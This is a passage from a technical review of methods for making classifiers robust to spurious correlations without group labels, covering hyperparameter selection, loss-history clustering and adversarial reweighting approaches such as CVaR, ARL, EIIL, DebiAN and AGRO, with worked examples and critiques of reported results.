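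They then used activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. DFR had moved the emphasis towards the lesion, but some maps still highlighted the patch. The individual features suggested a reason. DFR could keep features that responded only to the lesion, and set the weights to zero for those that responded only to patches or irrelevant areas. But it also kept some features that responded to the lesion when it was alone and switched to the patch when there was one. Changing the weight of such a feature can't recover the information about the lesion that it loses when a patch appears.

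The maps are weak evidence, since Le and colleagues show only a few examples and warn that the technique may be inaccurate. If the refitted model still treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should be less accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without, but it is 12.8 points more accurate. One possible explanation is that all the patches on malignant images were pasted in, while those on benign images were real. The refitted layer could have learned to treat pasted patches as a sign of malignancy, in which case the balanced data would have introduced a new spurious correlation. Testing the model on benign lesions with pasted patches would help to check this.

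## Choosing hyperparameters without group labels

AFR and SELF refit a network's last layer without group labels but use them to choose hyperparameters. The developer trains a model with each candidate combination and keeps the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which can't be measured without group labels.

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) lists 16 methods in its appendix that train without group labels. Nine of them need those labels for validation.

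### Why average accuracy picks the wrong model

A validation set normally comes from the same source as the training data and has the same correlation, so a model that relies on the spurious feature does well on it. This makes average validation accuracy, the obvious substitute when there are no group labels, an unreliable way to choose hyperparameters.

Suppose a developer trains on Waterbirds with three settings and gets the accuracies below. The last two columns show the average accuracy weighted by group proportions in the training set and in the published validation set, where backgrounds are evenly split.

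| Setting | Both majority groups | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Average, training proportions | Average, published validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 70% | 45% | 97.3% | 81.7% |
| B | 98% | 80% | 65% | 96.9% | 87.3% |
| C | 96% | 90% | 85% | 95.6% | 92.4% |

Setting C has the highest worst-group accuracy by 20 points, but the lowest average accuracy when groups are weighted by their training proportions. The majority groups contain 4,555 images and there are 56 waterbirds on land, so one point of accuracy on the majority groups affects the average as much as 81 points on waterbirds on land.

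The published validation set reverses the ranking. Someone used group labels to balance that set, so a developer who tunes on its plain average is using group information even without looking at the labels. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues weight each validation image by its group's share of the training data.

Using average accuracy to decide when to stop can also end training too soon. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on Waterbirds, accuracy on counterexamples kept rising during a period when majority-image accuracy and average accuracy both dipped. Developers often stop a run once validation accuracy has not improved for a few epochs (five in this study's main experiments), which can end training just as the network is becoming less dependent on the background.

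### The price of unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio that they call the price of unawareness (PoU):

$$\mathrm{PoU}=\frac{\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\mathrm{WGA}(f_\gamma)}{\mathrm{WGA}(f_{\hat\gamma})},\qquad \hat\gamma=\arg\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\ \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{val}}(f_\gamma)$$

Γ is the set of candidate settings, *f_γ* is the model trained with setting γ, and Acc_val is average validation accuracy. Both worst-group accuracies are measured on the test set. In the example, selecting by average accuracy gives setting A, so the ratio is 85/45 = 1.89. A ratio of 1 means selecting by average accuracy gives the highest worst-group accuracy available among the candidates.

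The researchers use the test set to find the best model for the numerator, so the ratio can't fall below 1 and may overstate what a developer with a labelled validation set would gain. They leave out settings where the chosen model has a worst-group accuracy of zero, because the ratio would be infinite.

The experiments measured how choosing hyperparameters without group labels affects worst-group accuracy for ERM and three methods that train without group labels. One of these, MaskTune, hides the parts of each image that an ERM model relies on most and then trains the model for one more epoch. The experiments used a ResNet-18 and, for CelebA, 15% of the training images. In the table, "chosen" is the worst-group accuracy of the model with the best average validation accuracy, and "mean" is the average worst-group accuracy over all the settings tried.

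| Method | Waterbirds: chosen | Waterbirds: mean | Waterbirds: PoU | CelebA: chosen | CelebA: mean | CelebA: PoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | 27.2% | 1.03 | 34.8% | 24.5% | 1.01 |
| Learning from Failure | 51.1% | 51.7% | 1.32 | 40.0% | 45.6% | 1.68 |
| Just Train Twice | 44.5% | 49.6% | 1.36 | 37.8% | 41.1% | 1.25 |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 46.8% | 1.53 | 37.0% | 29.9% | 1.07 |

A developer who picked a setting at random could expect the mean. Random choice would have done better than choosing by average accuracy for Just Train Twice on both datasets, MaskTune on Waterbirds, and Learning from Failure on CelebA.

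Researchers tried seven values, from 0.05 to 0.95, for the setting *q* in Learning from Failure. Choosing by average accuracy gave 0.05, the value closest to ordinary cross-entropy, on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but the best values for the worst group were 0.75 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on CelebA.

The ratio of the best setting's worst-group accuracy to the chosen model's is higher on other datasets. Learning from Failure had a ratio of 5.26 on a task of telling odd from even coloured digits, where the chosen model's worst-group accuracy was 3.0% and the best setting reached only about 16%. ERM has a ratio close to 1 on both datasets in the table because none of its settings did well on the worst group. The ratio measures how much a method loses to poor selection, so a low ratio doesn't mean that the method works.

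The accuracies in the table are also well below those in the original papers. One likely reason is that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters at the values that suited ERM. They also trained the identifier for at most 50 epochs, while Liu and colleagues found 60 best. "Best attainable" therefore means the best within a fairly narrow search. For Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, though, the ratio between results with and without group labels for tuning is similar, at 1.36 here and 1.39 in Liu and colleagues' results.

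### Using the whole loss history

One way to avoid the selection problem is to have nothing to select. Just Train Twice needs a stopping epoch because it looks at the identifier's errors at a single moment. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB), which uses the entire training run instead:

1. Train an identifier with ERM until it fits the training data, and record every example's loss at every epoch.
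2. Within each class, split these loss histories into two clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that groups points around their averages.
3. Treat the smaller cluster as the minority group, and add randomly chosen copies of its examples until it is as large as the other.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

By the end of training, majority images and counterexamples both have a loss near zero, but their loss histories still differ. If the 1,113 waterbirds split into clusters of 1,000 and 113, TAB adds 887 copies of images from the smaller cluster.

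On Waterbirds, the smaller clusters contained 41% of the counterexamples. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also report that counterexamples made up 66% of the enlarged training set, which can't be right. Half of that set comes from the larger clusters, where counterexamples are rare, so the share could not be much above 50% even if the smaller clusters contained only counterexamples. The 66% may be the share in the smaller clusters alone, in which case counterexamples would make up about a third of the enlarged set.

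TAB reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.9% on Waterbirds and 40.0% on CelebA, against 44.9% and 34.8% for ERM. Group DRO, with group labels for both training and validation, reached 68.5% and 85.7%. TAB closes nearly half the gap between ERM and Group DRO on Waterbirds but only about a tenth of it on CelebA. It beat the other label-free methods on Waterbirds mainly because selecting their hyperparameters by average accuracy gave them poor settings. Multiplying Learning from Failure's worst-group accuracy at the selected settings by the ratio of best to selected accuracy gives about 67% for its best settings, well above TAB.

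TAB did little harm where there was no known spurious correlation. On a task with 200 bird species, its average accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 74.8% for ERM and 69.9% for Just Train Twice. This matters to developers who don't know whether their data contain a shortcut.

TAB is claimed to have no hyperparameters, but it still has those of ordinary training, and it uses the learning rate and parameter penalty that gave ERM the best average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues had found that reweighting needs much stronger regularisation than ERM does, and average accuracy gives no reason to choose stronger regularisation. TAB also fixes the number of clusters at two per class, which may not suit a class with several minority groups.

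### Selecting on inferred groups

Other methods keep their settings but replace the group labels in validation with inferred groups. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, do this for last-layer retraining. Their method, Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling (EVaLS), starts from a network trained with ERM and divides the held-out data into two parts, one for refitting and one for selection:

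1. In the refitting part, take the *k* examples with the highest loss and the *k* with the lowest loss from each class.
2. Refit the last layer on these examples, with an ℓ₁ penalty of strength λ.
3. Split each class in the selection part into two inferred environments.
4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 for different values of *k* and λ, and keep the model with the best accuracy on its worst environment.

The high-loss examples should come mostly from minority groups and the low-loss ones from majority groups. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that some pair of cut-offs makes the two groups equal in size if the network's outputs for each group follow a bell curve and certain conditions hold. The proof doesn't give the cut-offs for a particular dataset, so *k* still has to be chosen by validation.

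For step 3 they use EIIL, the method that did well on CMNIST and badly on MCOLOR. It gives each example *i* a degree of membership *q_i(e)* in environment *e*, and looks for the memberships that maximise

$$\left\|\nabla_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\right\|_{w=1}$$

where Φ is the ERM network's output and *w* is a single number that scales it. Where the shortcut gives the right answer, making the outputs larger lowers the loss. Where it gives the wrong answer, making them smaller does. In a mixture of both kinds of example, these effects partly cancel, so the gradient is larger when an environment contains mostly one kind.

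The inferred environments only roughly match the true groups. On Waterbirds, the minority share differed between the two environments by 16.6 percentage points in one class and 50.5 in the other. On CelebA, the differences were 3.6 and 14.1 points. To measure how much this imprecision hurts performance, Ghaznavi and colleagues ran the same method with true group labels for selection. The third dataset in the table, UrbanCars, has two spurious features, the background and an extra object beside the car.

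| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| EVaLS, inferred environments | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| EVaLS, group labels for selection | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |

Doing without the group labels changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points in either direction. As with the other last-layer methods, the CelebA result is better evidence than the Waterbirds one, in this case because the balanced Waterbirds validation set supplied the data for both refitting and selection. The loss is small partly because EVaLS is not very sensitive to its settings. The best and worst settings differed by only about 10 points in validation accuracy on Waterbirds, but by about 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars.

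Group labels can even mislead if they cover only some of the spurious features. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset in which the lower half of each image has two such features, its style (a digit or an item of clothing) and its colour, and gave the methods labels for style alone. When colour matched the class 95% of the time, EVaLS reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.2% across all combinations of style and colour. EVaLS reached 48.5% when it used the style labels for selection, and DFR, which also used them for refitting, reached 42.7%. The gap between the two versions of EVaLS is small given that there were only three runs, but the version without style labels also did better at the two weaker colour correlations they tried.

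The theorem of Lin and colleagues still applies to EVaLS, and Ghaznavi and colleagues say the method isn't meant to avoid it. EVaLS makes a model robust against whatever the model has learned to rely on, and on MCOLOR that is the core feature. It also fails when the network's outputs contain little information about the groups. On CivilComments, the environments for the smaller class differed by only 0.8 points, and Ghaznavi and colleagues exclude that dataset and MultiNLI from the fully label-free version.

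*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) introduces uLA, which uses inferred groups for both training and hyperparameter selection. uLA fits a simple classifier on top of a network pretrained without class labels. It uses the classifier's predictions as a proxy for the spurious feature, both to adjust the training loss for the correlation and to divide the validation set into groups for choosing hyperparameters. uLA still has four hyperparameters of its own to choose, by Espinosa Zarlenga's count.

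The same study also questions the assumption that every group appears in the training data. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this on MPI3D, a collection of images of objects on a robotic arm, by leaving some combinations of attributes out of training. Existing methods that train without group labels then failed to improve on ERM. Reweighting can't help a group that has no training examples.

### Worst-class accuracy

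The least demanding substitute for group labels is the class labels, which the validation set already has. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the SubpopBench benchmark, found that choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class was surprisingly effective, even without group information. ShortcutProbe later used the same criterion.

In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images but 5.0% of the waterbirds, so they count for about four times as much in the accuracy of their class as in the overall average. In the training proportions, worst-class accuracy is 96.28% for setting A, 96.34% for B and 95.45% for C. Selecting by worst-class accuracy therefore picks B by 0.06 points, which reduces the price of unawareness from 1.89 to 1.31 but still misses C.

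Worst-class accuracy should work best when the worst group belongs to a rare class that the model performs poorly on overall. CelebA is an example, since only 15% of its images show blond people and the worst group is blond men. When the classes are equally common and difficult, worst-class accuracy is close to average accuracy and has the same weakness. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, also consider the datasets in *Change is Hard* less challenging than datasets with more classes and groups.

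### Checking the groups before training the final model

Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models to compare eight methods on larger problems. All eight depended heavily on their settings. The worst combination of settings in the recommended range achieved at most 30% of the best combination's worst-group accuracy. The average gap between overall and worst-group accuracy was no more than 5 points on datasets with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. They attribute the wider gaps mainly to the difficulty of finding settings that suit every poorly served group at once, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

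The search takes an especially large amount of compute for methods that infer groups, because a developer must infer the groups, train a full model on them and measure its accuracy for each candidate setting. Joshi and colleagues propose checking the inferred groups directly. They run the inference step on the validation set, classify each example as majority or minority, and score these classifications against the true group labels. This score correlated positively with the final model's worst-group accuracy, so a developer can discard poor groupings before training on them.

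They put the saving at about 100 times and illustrate it with a chart, but don't derive the number in the text. It probably comes from the lengths of the training runs. On SpuCoAnimals, a dataset of birds and dogs that they introduced, the identifier trains for one or two epochs and the final model for 100. Testing one grouping the usual way therefore takes 101 or 102 epochs, while checking it directly takes one or two, which is 51 to 101 times fewer.

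That factor applies to choosing the groups, and the final model also has its own settings. SPARE, a method that clusters an identifier's early outputs, has a search range on SpuCoAnimals of 16 combinations of settings for the inference step and 8 for the final training. A full search would train 128 final models. If a developer picked the best grouping first, they would need to train only 8, and the whole search would take about one-sixteenth of the computation.

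The check saves computation but not annotation, because it needs a validation set with group labels. Accuracy can be a misleading score for this check. In SpuCoAnimals, the majority groups make up 95% of the validation set, so a method that called every image "majority" would be 95% accurate. For such skewed sets, Joshi and colleagues prefer the precision of the inferred minority group, which is the share of images flagged as minority that belong to that group, measured in the class where this share is lowest. XRM makes a similar check without group labels by choosing its settings according to how many class labels its twin networks have changed.

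Some methods from 2026 no longer use group labels to choose settings. SAGE selects its models without them, and Kumar's perturbation test uses one fixed strength of blur. But a fixed setting can still contain group information if its designer or earlier researchers chose it by comparing worst-group accuracies on the same benchmark. For this reason, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran a new search for every method instead of reusing published settings.

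## Adversaries that reweight or regroup the training examples

Most of the methods so far find minority examples with a rule that someone fixed in advance, such as selecting whatever an early-stopped model misclassifies. Another family of methods learns the rule during training. A second set of variables, the adversary, assigns weights or groups to the training examples so as to raise the classifier's loss, while the classifier's parameters change to lower it. If θ stands for the classifier's parameters and φ for the adversary's variables, this is a minimax problem:

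$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ L(\theta,\phi)$$

In Group DRO, φ consists of one weight per labelled group. Without group labels, the adversary has to weight individual examples or create the groups itself, which gives it far more freedom.

### Cycling and collapse

Training usually alternates between the two sides. Some gradient steps change θ to lower the loss with φ fixed, and then others change φ to raise it with θ fixed. Each side's steps change the other side's problem, so training may never converge.

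Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its loss is 1 + θ on group A and 1 − θ on group B. The adversary gives A a weight of (1 + w)/2 and B a weight of (1 − w)/2, which makes the weighted loss 1 + θw. The best solution is θ = 0, where both groups have a loss of 1. With step size η, the alternating updates are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta w,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta\theta$$

The example starts at θ = 0.5 and w = 0, with η = 0.5. Group A has the higher loss, so its weight rises. After three rounds of updates, w is 0.52 and θ has fallen to 0.16. The groups are now nearly equal, but A still has most of the weight, so θ continues past zero and reaches −0.51 in the seventh round. Then B has the higher loss, and the same thing happens in reverse. θ and w return close to their starting values about every 12 rounds. A smaller step size slows the cycle without ending it, and if θ and w update simultaneously,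 each using the other's old value, they spiral outwards.

The average of θ over a full cycle is close to zero. Convergence theorems for convex losses, such as the one for Group DRO, are usually about this kind of average.

The adversary may also collapse to a degenerate solution, such as putting every example in the same group, which raises the loss but gives the classifier no information about the minority examples.

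### Conditional value at risk

The simplest adversary has no network and chooses the weights directly. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits how much weight any one of the *n* training examples can get:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\max_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad\sum_i q_i=1$$

The weighted loss is highest when the αn worst examples share all the weight equally, so CVaR is the mean loss of the worst fraction α of examples. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average loss. CVaR is also an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, even if the groups are unknown, because the adversary could spread the weight evenly over that group.

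Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a related adversary, which can choose any distribution within a given chi-square distance of the original. If the smallest group has a share α, well below half, a radius of (1/α − 1)² is enough to include that group's distribution. They were concerned with users who leave a service that works badly for them. In their simulation, two groups of equal size start with similar accuracy, and each round a new model trains on the users who remain. Chance errors make one group slightly smaller, and ERM then favours the larger group. After 500 rounds of ERM the smaller group has almost disappeared, but worst-case training prevented this.

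The guarantee covers every sufficiently large set of examples, including the mislabelled ones. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels are wrong at random, and a model that has learned the core feature gives probability *p* to the class that this feature indicates. Its loss is −log *p* on a correctly labelled example and −log(1 − *p*) on a mislabelled one. As long as *p* is above 0.5, the mislabelled examples have the highest losses and enter the worst fraction first. When α is at least 2ε, CVaR is lowest at

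$$p=1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

With 5% of labels wrong, the best *p* is 0.95 for ERM, 0.75 for α = 20% and 0.5 for α = 10%, where the model no longer distinguishes the classes. It stays at 0.5 for smaller α. Any guarantee for the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds requires α to be at most 1.2%, so 28 wrong labels among the 4,795 would be enough to reduce the best *p* to 0.5. A large network could avoid this by memorising the wrong labels, but it would also memorise the counterexamples.

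### Adversarially reweighted learning

With CVaR, an example's weight depends only on its loss. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, compute the weight from the example's features and class instead. Their adversary is a model *f_φ* with outputs between 0 and 1, and it can raise an example's weight only by also raising the weights of similar examples. A few scattered label errors therefore have less influence than a group of errors with something in common. The method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), solves

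$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,\ell(h_\theta(x_i),y_i),\qquad \lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j}f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}$$

where *h_θ* is the classifier. Without the division by the sum, the adversary could raise the loss indefinitely by multiplying every weight. The division fixes the average weight at 2, and the added 1 keeps every example in training. If *f_φ* is 0.1 for three examples and 0.9 for a fourth, their weights are 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 and 4.

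The adversary can be very small. A linear model worked best on Lahoti and colleagues' tabular datasets, and they warn that a more flexible one may overfit outliers. But a linear adversary can't represent every pattern of errors. In the Waterbirds dataset, a linear adversary whose inputs are the background and the class can give waterbirds on land the most weight by adding weight for land backgrounds and for waterbirds separately. Landbirds on water, the other minority group, then get the least weight. Giving both minority groups more weight than both majority groups requires an adversary that can represent an interaction between the two inputs.

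The table shows the lowest AUC among groups defined by race or sex. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The worst-case method is from Hashimoto and colleagues, tuned for overall AUC.

| Task | ERM | Worst-case training | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school admission (LSAC) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
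| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL used no group labels, even for tuning. Its gains were small, and on COMPAS it did slightly worse than ERM. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that wrong labels in COMPAS are the reason, which would also explain why worst-case training did so badly there. When they randomly flipped labels in the Adult data, ARL and worst-case training performed about equally until the share of wrong labels passed 20%, the value they had chosen for α in worst-case training. Above that, worst-case training deteriorated sharply. ARL also got worse as the noise increased.

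Much of the improvement on Adult may come from balancing the classes. Only 23% of the examples are positive, and ARL gave high weights even to positive examples that it already classified correctly. AUC in the smallest group rose from 0.875 with ERM to 0.942 with ARL. Weighting by true group membership alone gave 0.883, while weighting by group and class together gave 0.932.

These datasets test unequal performance more than spurious correlation. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) uses a version of Adult in which race and sex predict income in the training data, but the relation reverses in the test data. ERM scored 31.1%, ARL 61.3% and the paper's method, EIIL, 78.8%.

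### EIIL and invariant risk minimisation

EIIL builds on invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which starts from data already divided into environments, such as different hospitals. IRM looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. In practice it minimises

$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^{e}(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^{e}(w\,\Phi)\big\|_{w=1}\Big]$$

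where Φ is the model, *R^e* is its average loss in environment *e* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero when making the model's outputs larger or smaller would not help in that environment. A model that relies on the background pays this penalty when the background predicts the class better in one environment than in another.

EIIL keeps a reference model fixed, usually one trained with ERM, and splits the data to maximise this penalty, as in the environment step of EVaLS. Its adversary is therefore only a list of membership probabilities, one for each training example. IRM or Group DRO then trains a new model on the two environments.

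Suppose the reference model uses only the background in Waterbirds. It predicts "waterbird" for all 1,241 images with water, of which 1,057 show waterbirds and 184 show landbirds. If the waterbirds go into one environment and the landbirds into the other, that prediction is always right in the first and always wrong in the second. Splitting the images with land by whether the model's prediction is right then puts all the majority images in one environment and all the counterexamples in the other. A model can do well in both environments only by ignoring the background.

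However, putting every waterbird in one environment and every landbird in the other violates invariance just as strongly, even though this split contains no information about backgrounds. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the objective has several equally good solutions. Which one the algorithm reaches therefore also depends on other factors.

On Waterbirds, EIIL followed by Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with true group labels. EIIL worked better when the reference model was not fully trained. On CivilComments, where Creager and colleagues tuned every method using worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with group labels. Searching for a division of the training examples by gradient steps took too long on that dataset, so they instead separated the examples the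 reference model got wrong from those it got right. Just Train Twice makes the same division without an adversary.

EIIL's success depends on which feature its reference model learns, as an experiment with coloured digits shows. Colour matched the training label about 85% of the time, and Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels, which determines how well shape predicts the label. With more than 20% wrong, the ERM reference model learned colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. With less than 10% wrong, ERM learned shape, the core feature, and EIIL failed for the same reason as on MCOLOR. When they programmed the reference model to use colour, EIIL worked at every noise level.

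EIIL can't cycle because its reference model never changes. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the environments and updating the new model, and found no benefit. They point out that alternating is conceptually difficult because the final model should be invariant across all the environments found during training, and the latest division is only one of them.

### DebiAN

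A fixed reference model reveals only its own shortcuts, and a classifier may pick up others later in training. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, therefore train a discoverer and a classifier in alternation. For images of one class, the discoverer predicts which of two groups each image belongs to. Its main loss is

$$-\log\left|\bar{P}_{+}-\bar{P}_{-}\right|$$

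where the two terms are the average probabilities that the classifier gives to the correct class in each group. The discoverer lowers this loss by finding two groups that the classifier treats as differently as possible. The classifier then trains with a weight of 1 plus the probability that an image belongs to the group with the lower average, so no weight exceeds 2. Since the two networks have separate losses, DebiAN isn't strictly a minimax problem, although the networks have opposing aims.

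The discoverer can cheat by putting every image in one group. The empty group's average then counts as zero, so the gap equals the average of the full group. If the classifier gives four images probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75, splitting them into the two best and the two worst gives a gap of 0.185, while putting all four together gives 0.87. The incentive to collapse grows as the classifier improves. DebiAN therefore adds a penalty for groups of unequal size:

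$$-\log\left(1-\left|s_{+}-s_{-}\right|\right)$$

where *s₊* and *s₋* are the groups' shares of the images. But minority groups really are small. About 5% of the waterbirds in Waterbirds are on land, so the correct division has shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and a penalty of 2.3. Suppose the classifier gives one probability to every majority image and a lower one to every minority image. Adding majority images to the minority group then narrows the gap and lowers the penalty by amounts that cancel exactly, until the groups are equal in size. The combined loss is therefore the same for the correct division and for one in which nine-tenths of the "minority" group are majority images. Li, Hoogs and Xu acknowledge the trade-off, and found that the penalty still helped slightly in practice, raising mean accuracy from 70.6% to 72.0% in the experiment below.

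One test of DebiAN used images of digits with two spurious colours. The left colour matches the digit in 99% of the training images and the right colour in 95%.

| Left colour | Right colour | ERM | Learning from Failure | EIIL | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Matches | Conflicts | 97.1% | 4.7% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Conflicts | Matches | 27.5% | 98.6% | 70.8% | 76.5% |
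| Conflicts | Conflicts | 5.2% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 16.0% |
| Mean | | 57.4% | 52.0% | 69.7% | 72.0% |

Learning from Failure detected only the left colour, and its final model switched to relying on the right one. DebiAN's discoverer initially detected both colours with about 60% to 70% accuracy, but this later fell to 50%, which is chance. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the classifier relying less on colour. But the classifier gets only 16% right when both colours mislead it, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits, so it still depended on the colours after the discoverer had stopped detecting them.

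On CelebA, DebiAN raised worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 52.9%, compared with 46.1% for EIIL and 43.3% for Learning from Failure. Li, Hoogs and Xu chose the stopping epoch without group labels. The discoverer can also help people find shortcuts they hadn't thought to look for. For a classifier of perceived gender, it separated photographs by how much hair was visible. In a collection of scenes, it separated indoor restaurants from outdoor ones, where the classifier did worse.

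### AGRO

Two groups per class may be too few when a dataset has several shortcuts. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, train a small network, the grouper, to divide the data into more groups, between 6 and 24 in their main experiments. An example can belong partly to several groups. If *L_g* is the loss of group *g* and *p_g* is its share of the data, AGRO solves

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\max_{q}\sum_{g}q_g\,L_g(\theta,\phi),\qquad 0\le q_g\le\frac{p_g}{\alpha},\quad\sum_g q_g=1$$

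The inner maximum is CVaR with groups in place of single examples. The grouper's parameters φ determine the groups, and training alternates between two rounds:

1. In the primary round, the grouper stays fixed. The algorithm ranks the groups by loss, gives a weight of 1/α to the worst ones, which together make up a fraction α of the data, and gives 0.1 to the rest. It then updates the task model to lower the weighted loss.
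2. In the adversary round, the task model stays fixed and the grouper changes the memberships to raise the loss of the worst groups.

The second round departs from its stated aim of raising the worst groups' loss. The algorithm gives the worst groups a weight of α and the others a weight of 1, then raises the weighted loss. A high-loss example adds more to this total outside the worst groups than inside them, so the rule should lead the grouper to move it out. Paranjape and colleagues don't explain how this raises the worst groups' loss.

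The grouper receives the class label, features from a general pretrained model, and features and predicted probabilities from ERM models. To find errors on the training data, Paranjape and colleagues use cross-validation to produce the ERM outputs. They split the training data into several parts and, for each part, train an ERM model on the others and use it to compute the features and probabilities for the held-out part.

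A randomly initialised grouper puts all the examples in one group, which turns the method back into ERM. To avoid this, Paranjape and colleagues first train the grouper to reproduce clusters from DOMINO, an existing tool that groups examples with similar features, labels and errors. They also found that switching between the two networks after every batch lowered worst-group performance, so each round lasts one or more epochs. They ran the adversary round only once, so AGRO as tested is a single adversarial regrouping followed by ordinary training on the worst groups. More rounds brought no improvement and took a lot of computation, because every new task model needs a new set of features.

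The table gives accuracy on the main known worst group in each dataset. Group DRO is the only method that uses true group labels.

| Group | ERM | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | GEORGE | EIIL | AGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, negation | 75.8% | 84.2% | 71.9% | 54.3% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 90.2% | 97.7% | 83.5% | 96.2% | 78.8% | 96.2% |
| CelebA, blond men | 39.6% | 86.8% | 75.8% | 57.7% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
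| CivilComments, toxic comments mentioning Black people | 58.3% | 71.7% | 40.7% | 52.8% | 88.7% | 72.0% |
| Mean | 66.0% | 85.1% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 74.8% | 79.9% |

AGRO comes within two points of Group DRO on three datasets but falls 17.6 points short on CelebA. Results on CivilComments vary by group, and Group DRO is over 15 points ahead on toxic comments about LGBTQ people and on those about smaller religions.

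Paranjape and colleagues report an average relative gain of 8% over earlier group-discovery methods, but their accuracies don't reproduce it. By the means in the table, AGRO leads EIIL, the best earlier method, by 5.1 points, or 6.9%. On MultiNLI alone, the relative gain over EIIL is 8.1%. Compared with the best earlier method on each dataset, AGRO is ahead on MultiNLI, level on Waterbirds and behind on CelebA and CivilComments.

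The baselines differ from their original versions too. Paranjape and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for accuracy on the ERM model's errors, without true group labels, which may explain why it did worse than ERM on three datasets. They used class labels as EIIL's groups on every dataset here except Waterbirds. They say the original code did the same on large datasets, whereas Creager and colleagues describe dividing examples into errors and correct predictions. Using class labels probably explains EIIL's high score on CivilComments, because all three reported groups contain only toxic comments, and any method that puts more weight on the toxic class should do well on them.

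Paranjape and colleagues present AGRO as fully label-free and select the model by its accuracy on the groups AGRO discovers. But they report in the appendix that they tuned α on known worst-group accuracy, which would make AGRO label-free only during training. On MultiNLI, selecting the model using a known group gave the same result as using discovered groups, but α was one of the two settings that mattered most.

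When Paranjape and colleagues increased the number of groups to 500 on CelebA, one group contained photographs of a red-haired celebrity whom the dataset labels as blond. The task model had correctly predicted "not blond" for these photographs. With small enough groups, the adversary can single out label errors much as CVaR does.

### What a learned adversary adds

A fixed rule about errors treats all of a model's mistakes alike, while a learned adversary can search for what they have in common. AGRO tests most directly whether this helps. Training Group DRO on the DOMINO clusters gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.8% on MultiNLI, and letting the grouper adjust the clusters raised it to 79.2%. On Waterbirds, the same change raised accuracy from 77.4%, which was below ERM, to 94.7%. The Waterbirds figures all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 133, the number of waterbirds on land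 in the validation set, so Paranjape and colleagues probably measured them on the data they used for model selection. The 17-point gain is still too large to be the effect of a few images.

The groups can also be meaningful to people. In a small study, annotators saw a few examples from one AGRO group and picked which of two further examples belonged with them. They were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their attempts to change the model's predictions pointed to patterns such as the use of words like "all" and "only" in sentence pairs that the model classified as neutral. Such patterns would be harder to see in a list of weights for single examples.

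An adversary that adapts during training could in principle also find a second shortcut after the classifier has stopped using the first, but the evidence for this is weaker. DebiAN adapts, but its accuracy with two misleading colours was low. EIIL gained nothing from repeated updates, and AGRO stopped after one.
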